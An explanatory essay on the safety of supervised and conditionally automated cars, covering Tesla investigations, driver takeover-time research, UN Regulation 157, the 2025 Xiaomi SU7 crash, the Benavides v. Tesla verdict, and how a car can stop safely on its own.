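NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot focused on whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger controls and alerts. When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA then opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because cars with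 the update had continued to crash.

A later inquiry concerns how Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles poor camera visibility. The software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or something similar has degraded the view, and to warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software gave no warning or gave one only just before impact in the crashes the agency reviewed. In the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

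The inquiry identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla has since developed an update to the detection software that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of the nine. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Electrek reported that the agency had two other inquiries into Full Self-Driving open at that point, one into traffic violations and one into Tesla's crash reporting.

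A driver who has had months of trouble-free travel is likely to depend on warnings, although Tesla can reply that a supervising driver should watch the road whether or not a warning sounds. Low sun or dust in the air can blind people as well as cameras, so the driver is least able to help when the system is most likely to need it.

### Could automation with an inattentive driver still be safer?

Drivers are inattentive without automation too. In the Volvo trial, they spent 10% to 19% of their manual driving time on other tasks. A car that keeps its lane and distance while the driver reaches for a drink may prevent a crash. Supervised automation could therefore make driving safer overall even if drivers watch less carefully, as long as it corrects more dangerous mistakes than it makes without the driver catching them.

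Tesla's figures are the most favourable evidence. In late 2025 the company claimed that drivers using Full Self-Driving covered about 5 million miles for every collision severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, compared with about 700,000 miles for the average American driver. But the average driver has an older car, and many older cars lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla owners also decide when to use the system and often take over when the road looks difficult, so the system drives the easier miles.

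The crash counts may also be incomplete. During the visibility inquiry, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Missing crashes are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Tesla would have had to miss six out of every seven. Differences in cars, drivers and roads could explain much more of it.

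In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation, and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. These were early systems and the newest ones are far more capable, so the result may not apply to cars sold in 2026.

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. Reagan and colleagues cite a series of studies in which cars with crash-avoidance features had significantly fewer crashes. Supporters of supervised automation therefore need to show that it is safer than a person driving a modern car with emergency braking, which steps in when the driver makes a mistake but otherwise leaves them driving.

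## Whether a driver can take back control in time

A driver who has stopped watching the road can still prevent a crash by taking back control before the car reaches the hazard. Most people can get a hand back on the wheel within a second or two. Understanding the situation on the road may take longer, and a driver who acts before then may do the wrong thing.

### From the warning to steady control

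Suppose a crash blocks the lane ahead of a conditionally automated car, and the car sounds a takeover request while the driver is reading on their phone. The driver notices the sound, looks up, puts the phone down, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the brake. They then have to spot the stationary cars and any traffic alongside, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. Finally, they have to steady the car, which may be swerving or slowing sharply after their first movement.

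These steps overlap, and a driver's hand may reach the wheel before the driver understands the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready whatever the situation, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the system can no longer cope, such as the crash ahead. Takeover quality is how well the driver's actions dealt with the situation. It can be poor even when takeover time is short, for example if the driver swerves into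 a lorry after 1.5 seconds. Quality is also harder to compare between studies, because they use many different measures. The review found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and no agreed standard.

How quickly and how well drivers take over depend on partly different things. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gave 57 drivers in a simulator seven seconds to steer round a crash, and analysed 466 takeovers. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded sooner. The quality of the takeover depended more on how far their abilities exceeded what the situation demanded. The type of hazard also matters. In a simulator experiment by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than stationary crashes, while a conversation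 or a memory task made less difference.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It analysed 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry.

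Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same study to isolate the effect of each condition. The last column of the table shows their results as distance travelled at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | 48 m further |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s | 43 m further |
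| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | 10 m further |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 s | 51 m less |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | 36 m less |
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s | 49 m further |

The results for closed eyes and for types of warning are less certain than the others because they come from five studies or fewer. Drivers need much longer to take back control when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen, probably because they have to put the phone down first. Drivers also take longer when they have more time available, but this is no cause for concern, since they can use the extra time to look around before they act.

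### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

The drivers who crash are mostly not average, so an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is limited reassurance even when a car gives its driver seven seconds to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that their own pooled averages hide how long some individuals took.

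Takeover times are skewed, with a few drivers taking much longer than average. In one experiment cited in the 2026 review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about 8% would have taken more than seven seconds and 1.2% more than ten. A designer who assumed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would expect only 0.1% to take more than ten seconds, about a twelfth of the lognormal estimate.

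Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to widen the spread. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A handheld phone may therefore delay the slowest drivers by considerably more than the average of 1.33 seconds.

The driver's first input also has to come early enough to work. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road and the car holds its speed until the driver brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared. The latest moment to start braking is the time budget minus v/2a, where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the braking rate.

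| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Latest start with a ten-second budget | Latest start with a seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 28 m | 8.3 s | 5.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 77 m | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 130 m | 6.4 s | 3.4 s |

At 130 km/h, a seven-second warning leaves only 3.4 seconds to start braking. On the lognormal estimate, about two thirds of the older readers would start too late, compared with 12% after a ten-second warning. Both shares would probably be lower in a real emergency, because the experiment was not urgent and people respond faster when they see danger. Some drivers could also brake harder or steer round the obstacle. Even so, the seven seconds that researchers have often allowed distracted drivers leave little margin at motorway speed.

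Experiments can also exclude some of the worst cases. In the study with 57 drivers, the researchers excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers because the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched to manual driving. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an estimate of the risk on real roads should include drivers who forget the button.

### How well simulator results apply to real roads

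Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. The simulator's realism had no significant effect on takeover time, but even an elaborate simulator cannot reproduce months of uneventful driving. Volunteers also know that the experimenters want to see a takeover. In the study with 57 drivers, each person went through nine sessions, and the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each one. Since practice alone cuts about a second from the response, a driver facing their first request after months of ordinary use may well be slower than the average driver in these studies.

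Fear could have the opposite effect in real cars, because drivers in a simulator know a crash can't hurt them. The 2026 review cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, that took 1.14 seconds on average. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a phone would take over.

The best recent evidence from ordinary roads concerns supervised automation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. They analysed the 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or went on following another car, and left out those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Most of these drivers took over without being asked, so the recordings cannot be used to measure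 takeover time, but they do show how the danger changed after the driver took over.

The researchers measured time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The conflicts took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of them lasted longer than five seconds.

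A driver can be braking hard enough to avoid a crash while the time to collision is still falling. In the example, braking at 2 metres per second squared would prevent a crash if the car ahead kept its speed, since the gap would shrink by only 25 metres. But the time to collision would fall at first. It rises only when the braking exceeds the closing speed squared, divided by the gap, which is 3.3 metres per second squared at the start. The finding is still a good reason not to treat the first touch of the brake as the end of the emergency. The data cover only drivers who did take over, so they don't measure how often drivers fail to.

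### The ten-second rule

The main international rule on takeover requests in conditionally automated cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The original version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

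If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must keep driving and, within four seconds, strengthen the warning and add a signal that the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop itself, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request began.

This comes close to guaranteeing ten seconds' notice only for planned requests, such as those before a motorway exit, not for every hazard. The car must make planned requests early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 163 to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for the manoeuvre. It must therefore make the request at least 524 metres before the exit. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds still has more than 400 metres left.

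For sudden events, such as a load falling from a truck, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. At 130 km/h, it would reach an obstacle 150 metres ahead in 4.2 seconds, before the ten seconds are up. The regulation therefore requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre itself, with full braking if necessary. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it could stop in about 81 metres. An average driver would travel 98 metres before touching the brake and could not stop in the remaining 52.

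The ten seconds also do not apply to severe failures, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake fault or a burst tyre. The car may then start its stopping manoeuvre at once. The regulation allows for the possibility that a system in this state no longer meets its requirements, and obliges it only to aim to return control to the driver safely.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. If the car has not detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If another 15 seconds pass without a suitable response, it issues a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep just after showing these signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request, and the car would normally wait another ten before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled nearly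 two kilometres by then. That is acceptable while the system is driving well, but the driver would not be ready to respond to a sudden fault during that time.

If the driver responds to a request to take over only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must check that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task, before it switches off automated driving. This is a sensible protection against a reflex grab, but it cannot show that the driver has understood the scene.

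### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

The ten-second rule does not cover supervised cars, whose drivers are supposed to be watching already. A separate United Nations regulation covers these cars and leaves responsibility with the driver. A warning in one of them may therefore come very late, as it did in China on the night of 29 March 2025.

Three students were travelling on an expressway in Anhui province in a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car made by the Chinese phone company. Its Navigate on Autopilot system was steering and controlling the speed. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side, according to Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three died. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) and Carscoops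 reported the timeline that Xiaomi published from the car's data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | System switched on, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead, and the system starts to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22 degrees to the left and applies 31% braking |
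| Within about three seconds | Car hits the barrier at 97 km/h |

The driver responded about a second after the warning, much faster than the average in the pooled experiments. But if the impact came four seconds after the warning, the car covered only about 120 metres in that time. At 116 km/h, a driver with an average takeover time would need about 153 metres to stop, 88 before braking and 65 while braking, even at 8 metres per second squared. Someone relying on that warning would therefore probably have hit the barrier, though harder braking could have made the impact less severe and the right steering might have avoided it.

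It is unclear why the warning came so late. The car was the basic version, which used cameras and lacked lidar, the laser sensor fitted to more expensive models (Gizmochina, 2025). Lidar might have detected the barrier sooner, but the timeline alone is not enough to establish that, or what the driver was doing just before the warning. The hands-off warning had come more than seven minutes earlier and the distraction warning sixteen, so neither is good evidence that the driver was inattentive at the end. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks well before the car did.

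Shen reported that the authorities in Tongling had set up an investigation team, but the timeline is Xiaomi's own account, and the company has an obvious interest in how people read it. The statement that the driver had taken over may matter for legal responsibility, but it does not show that the driver still had a realistic chance of avoiding the crash. There was also a dispute about whether people could have opened the doors after the impact. Xiaomi said all four doors had mechanical releases that worked without the battery.

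### When the car gives no warning

When an automated system fails silently, it issues no takeover request, so takeover time cannot be measured from the request as usual. The important measure is how much time remains before the collision when the driver acts.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and exposed each to six silent failures. In some, a pedestrian crossed against a red light or a parked car pulled out, both in plain view. In others, an object such as a parked vehicle or an advertising board hid the hazard at first. The driver did not take over at all in 32 of the 218 failures in the results (15%). Night-time cut the odds of a takeover by a factor of about 15, and the odds were about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden.

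The researchers counted a takeover as a success as soon as the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake by 10%. The simulator paused at that point, so the study did not show whether the drivers in the 186 successes would have avoided a crash. On average, drivers acted only 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h a car travels 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so many of these takeovers might have come too late. The drivers had also practised with a silent failure beforehand and met six more in one trip, which would have made them unusually suspicious of the car.

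### Earlier warnings, readiness estimates and displays

Giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point. Across the ten experiments compared in Liang and colleagues' review, the recommended time budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of six seconds. Drivers appear to use the extra time to prepare rather than just delay. In one of the experiments, raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds lengthened the average takeover time by only one second. Very early requests do little to improve safety further, and drivers may take them for false alarms if they can see nothing wrong.

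Maps can give early notice of an exit, but the car cannot warn of an unmapped obstacle until it is within sensor range. If the car can recognise the obstacle from 253 metres, the warning comes seven seconds before a collision at 130 km/h and nine seconds before one at 100 km/h. Because the slower car also needs less room to stop, its driver has 6.3 seconds to begin firm braking, compared with 3.4 seconds at 130 km/h. Driving more slowly where sensor range is too short is therefore a strong alternative to better sensors, though buyers may not like it.

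A car could also estimate how long its driver will need to take over and adjust the warning to match. The review recommends allowing the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. It considers wheel and pedal sensors well tested for such predictions, but gaze tracking and especially heart-rate monitoring less mature. The approach should work for planned requests, where the car can choose when to ask. It can do much less for sudden ones, where the driver may need eight seconds to respond to an obstacle four seconds away. The car could still use the estimate beforehand, by slowing down or by asking for the driver's attention while the road is clear.

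For silent failures, the most plausible aid is a display of what the car has detected and its planned path. Wang and colleagues tested three versions, projected onto the view ahead. One drew boxes around detected objects, another drew the planned path, and the third did both. An attentive driver could then notice that a pedestrian had no box, or that the path ran through them.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points, on a scale where the average was 5.2. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. With 12 people per group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the displays may still help. A further analysis suggested that they helped indirectly, by raising awareness. But showing the planned path raised trust by 16 points, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by 21,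 on a scale where the average was 46. The added trust is worrying when the car fails to see a pedestrian, because a driver who trusts the car more may be less inclined to check for a missing box.

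## How rare failures and inattention combine across a fleet

A supervised car that makes a dangerous mistake crashes only if the driver fails to recover. Makers try to reduce these mistakes, but drivers who rarely see one tend to watch less carefully. Some of the safety gained from fewer mistakes can therefore be lost because drivers catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### Multiplying the two rates

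Let f be the number of failures per mile that need a driver to step in. Let q be the chance that the driver does not recover from one, whether because they miss it, act too late or do the wrong thing. Then:

unrecovered failures per mile = f × q(f)

The notation q(f) means that q depends on f. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) included this product in the total failure rate of test cars with a human supervisor. They suggested that a similar analysis could work for cars sold to the public.

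If failures become ten times rarer, unrecovered failures become rarer only if q grows less than tenfold. The rates in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 10 billion supervised miles a year, or about 5,700 miles for each of the 1.74 million subscribers to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

| Miles per failure | Share drivers miss | Miles per unrecovered failure | Unrecovered failures a year |
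|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 2 million | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 50% | 2 million | 5,000 |

If drivers miss 5% of failures, a tenfold improvement in the software only halves the number of unrecovered failures. At 10% there is no gain, and at 20% the car is more dangerous than it was before the improvement. But q cannot exceed 100%, so once drivers miss nearly every failure, further software improvements reduce unrecovered failures almost proportionally.

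Many unrecovered failures, such as a drift into an empty lane, would do no harm. If one in 100 killed somebody, 10,000 failures a year would cause 100 deaths. At the average US death rate, 10 billion miles of ordinary driving would cause about 110. So a supervised fleet could have thousands of unrecovered failures a year and still be about as safe as other traffic. However, the model leaves out crashes caused by other people and by drivers who take over when nothing is wrong.

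### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman (2019) describes how supervision might change as a test car improves. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds is not fit for road testing. When failures are fairly frequent, the supervisor expects another one soon and stays alert. When they become infrequent, the supervisor loses focus, but the car still fails too often to drive unsupervised. Koopman calls this stage the "valley of degraded supervision". Beyond it, failures are so rare, and the car detects so many of them in time to give a warning, that even a fairly disengaged supervisor is good enough.

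In the table, the row with 20% missed is the bottom of such a valley. Koopman's curves are also hypothetical, and they describe paid test drivers rather than car owners.

Nobody has measured q at values of f as low as those on the road. In *From Awareness to Intent*, the drivers did not take over in 15% of silent failures, but they met six failures in one trip. In an experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial included a silent failure in which the car headed for the side of a motorcycle unless the driver stepped in. Experimenters need frequent failures to get enough data, so they measure q where f is thousands of times higher than on the road. Owners will probably miss a larger share of failures because they meet them so much less often.

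### When failures and inattention coincide

Suppose a maker estimates that its system fails once per 100,000 miles and that drivers would miss a failure on 5% of miles. Multiplying the two averages gives one unrecovered failure per 2 million miles. The true rate is higher if drivers are less attentive on the miles where the system is more likely to fail.

Long night drives could raise both rates, because the cameras see less and the driver is tired and bored. In this invented example, these drives make up a fifth of the mileage.

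| Driving | Share of miles | Failures per 100,000 miles | Share missed | Unrecovered failures per million fleet miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 80% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| Long night drives | 20% | 3 | 15% | 0.9 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 1 | 5%, averaged over miles | 1.0 |

The averages are the same as before, but the fleet now has one unrecovered failure per million miles, twice the rate given by multiplying the averages. Night driving accounts for 90% of these failures. The average of f × q equals the product of the averages plus their covariance, which measures how much f and q rise and fall together.

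The covariance can also be negative. Busy city streets may confuse the software more often than empty motorways, but they also keep drivers awake. A maker can avoid the problem by measuring q as the share of actual failures that drivers missed, which is 10% in this example. Gaze data from ordinary driving cannot provide that figure because they weight every mile equally.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures, such as those that follow a bad software update, are neither random nor independent. Suppose drivers are used to a system that fails once per 100,000 miles, and they miss 10% of its failures. A bad update then makes failures ten times as frequent. Drivers would eventually become more watchful, but in the first week they would still miss 10%, and the fleet would have about 1,900 unrecovered failures instead of 190.

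### A million takeover requests

In conditionally automated cars, q includes the share of takeover requests that go unanswered. No carmaker appears to publish that share. If it is one in 1,000, which is only an assumption, cars would have to stop themselves 1,000 times for every million requests.

If 100,000 owners each made two motorway trips per working day, and each trip ended with a request to take over before the exit, the fleet would receive a million requests a week. If one request in 1,000 went unanswered, about 200 cars a day would have to stop because a driver was asleep, ill, confused or too slow. Each owner would go about two years between unanswered requests and might reasonably regard the stopping manoeuvre as something for emergencies, but the maker has to treat it as a daily event.

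The 200 would not be spread evenly either. If sudden snow caused 50,000 cars to issue requests within half an hour, then at the same rate 50 of them would stop themselves, on roads where other drivers were already struggling to stop.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The main American court case on an inattentive driver and supervised automation arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely agreed on.

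George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on near his home, on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. He had bought the car partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph on Card Sound Road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. The car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

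About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. It went through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Several of the risks in the model coincided here. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on this road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have caused another.

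In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. Law360 reported a total award of $329 million, which included McGee's share of the compensation. Tesla's share was $243 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026): $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

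Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the appeal was still undecided in November, when Tesla again argued that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

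### Who answers for a predictable lapse?

McGee had agreed to supervise Autopilot, and each time he switched on its steering, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that a manufacturer does not insure the public against reckless customers. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on that road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused false alarms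 and rear-end crashes. It also warns of an "innovation tax", since Tesla might have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance.

The argument about what was standard is weaker for the first two features than for the third. Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so the car could detect what kind of road it was on. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, since 2017, so both features were clearly possible even though few cars had either.

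Those who hold the maker responsible can point to the results across all drivers. In the first row of the table, drivers step in and prevent a bad outcome in 99% of a million failures, which leaves 10,000 unrecovered. Even if every driver has promised to watch, the maker can predict roughly how many will lapse, though not which ones. Each driver can improve only their own attention, but the maker can prevent 5,000 unrecovered failures a year with a design change that halves q.

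Florida law gives this argument some support. One of its tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. The 23 strikeouts strengthen the argument, because Tesla had a record of McGee's own inattention as well as a general expectation that some drivers would lapse. The plaintiffs also say he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

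The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a complex system's failure, who takes the blame despite having had limited control (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a similar way, the person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

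One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft for the four minutes before it hit the sea. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish also points out that under certification rules, an autopilot is considered to work correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if pilots are bad at taking over, so a failed takeover counts as the pilot's failure.

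The term fits McGee less well than the pilots, because he chose to speed and look down, and he had far more control than someone warned one second before a crash. Elish's article is also about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. But the jury declined to put all the fault on McGee, which would have treated the car's permissive design as irrelevant.

Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to anything. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that an earlier jury cleared Tesla in a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, and that Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. A maker can reasonably cite a driver's promise to supervise against the driver's own claim, but that promise is a poor answer to a bystander, who bears the risk whether the driver or the maker was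 careless.

The driver and the maker can both be at fault, because lowering either f or q would have made the crash less likely. That supports some liability for Tesla, though it does not settle the size of the award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, especially when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such awards encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). That probably depends on whether makers respond by improving supervision or withdrawing the feature.

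### Three ways to reduce unrecovered failures

Stricter supervision lowers q. Koopman calls it "dangerously incorrect" to relax supervision as a test car matures, because the supervisor needs more support as the car enters the valley. A manufacturer could block the system on unsuitable roads, or make a lockout last a week instead of letting the driver reset it by shifting into Park.

A monitoring system could also check what the driver is looking at. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), seven people acted as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. At a busy junction, the system compared the direction of the driver's head with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected. It classified attention as low on 10 of the laps. This is more informative than checking whether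 the driver faces forward, but it does not cover fatigue. It also cannot detect whether the driver has noticed a pedestrian the car has missed, which is when supervision matters most.

Stricter supervision removes much of the convenience that people pay for. It may also lead the least attentive drivers to go back to manual driving. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone in a car without Autopilot.

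A company can instead skip the supervised stage and sell nothing until the car can drive alone. MITRE (2021), a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, warned that systems relying on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, and that a staged introduction with humans in the loop may not be feasible. Google reached a similar view in the early 2010s and abandoned a supervised motorway system after employees testing it napped and used their phones at speed.

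With this approach, the company gives up early income, billions of miles of data from customers, and the chance to prevent crashes with a supervised version in the meantime. The software also has to be much more reliable, because q is 100% without a driver. A system that fails once per 10,000 miles would have 100 times as many unrecovered failures as in the first row of the table. The company still needs test drivers while it improves the software, so the valley remains a problem during development.

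The remaining option is to keep the driver's seat but stop counting on the person in it. The car then needs its own protection against each failure, such as emergency braking with separate sensors or a way to stop safely. If drivers would have recovered from 90% of failures, the backup has to handle 90% to match them. The backup costs money, and some trips will end in a stop where a person could have driven on. The fleet also loses the benefit of drivers' lapses being fairly independent, which means most drivers may still catch a fault shared by every car, while a fault in the automatic backup could make it fail in all of them.

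Adding sensors to the millions of supervised cars already on the road is rarely practical, and it is too late for those cars to skip the supervised stage. Their makers can still tighten supervision with a software update, at least in cars that have a cabin camera.

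## What counts as a safe stop

A car that cannot rely on its driver needs a way to stop by itself. Under several current definitions, the minimal risk condition can include a stop in the middle lane of a motorway at night as well as one in an empty car park.

### The stopped state and the manoeuvre that reaches it

The minimal risk condition is the state in which the car ends up. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there, and may be a few seconds of braking or several minutes of slow travel to a lay-by. The car can complete the manoeuvre without incident but stop somewhere dangerous, or cause a crash on the way to a safe place.

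If the car with the blinded camera is travelling at 65 mph in the middle lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in about seven seconds and 106 metres. While it brakes, the main danger is that the driver behind reacts too late. Once it has stopped, the danger depends on where it is standing and for how long.

Suppose an automated car stops in a lane used by 1,200 vehicles an hour and stands there for 20 minutes before anyone moves it. In that time, 400 drivers have to notice it and go round it. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to, the chance of a collision would be about 4%. If the car had reached the shoulder and each passing driver had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of drifting into it, the chance would be about 0.04%. Both rates are invented, but the risk depends on how long the car stands there as well as where it stops, and halving the wait halves the risk.

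A pause in a trip, like those of the Waymos at San Francisco's dark traffic lights, is also different because the trip is due to continue. But a paused car may block the road just as much.

### Five ways to stop

In straight-line braking, the car holds its wheels straight and brakes. It needs only working brakes and a signal to apply them, so it is the last resort when the computer or the steering has failed. It works badly on bends. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, which is gentle enough for a motorway, a car that goes straight for 106 metres ends up 5.6 metres to the side of its original path, in the next lane or beyond. Braking twice as hard reduces this to 1.4 metres, which still puts part of the car over the line and gives the driver behind less time to react.

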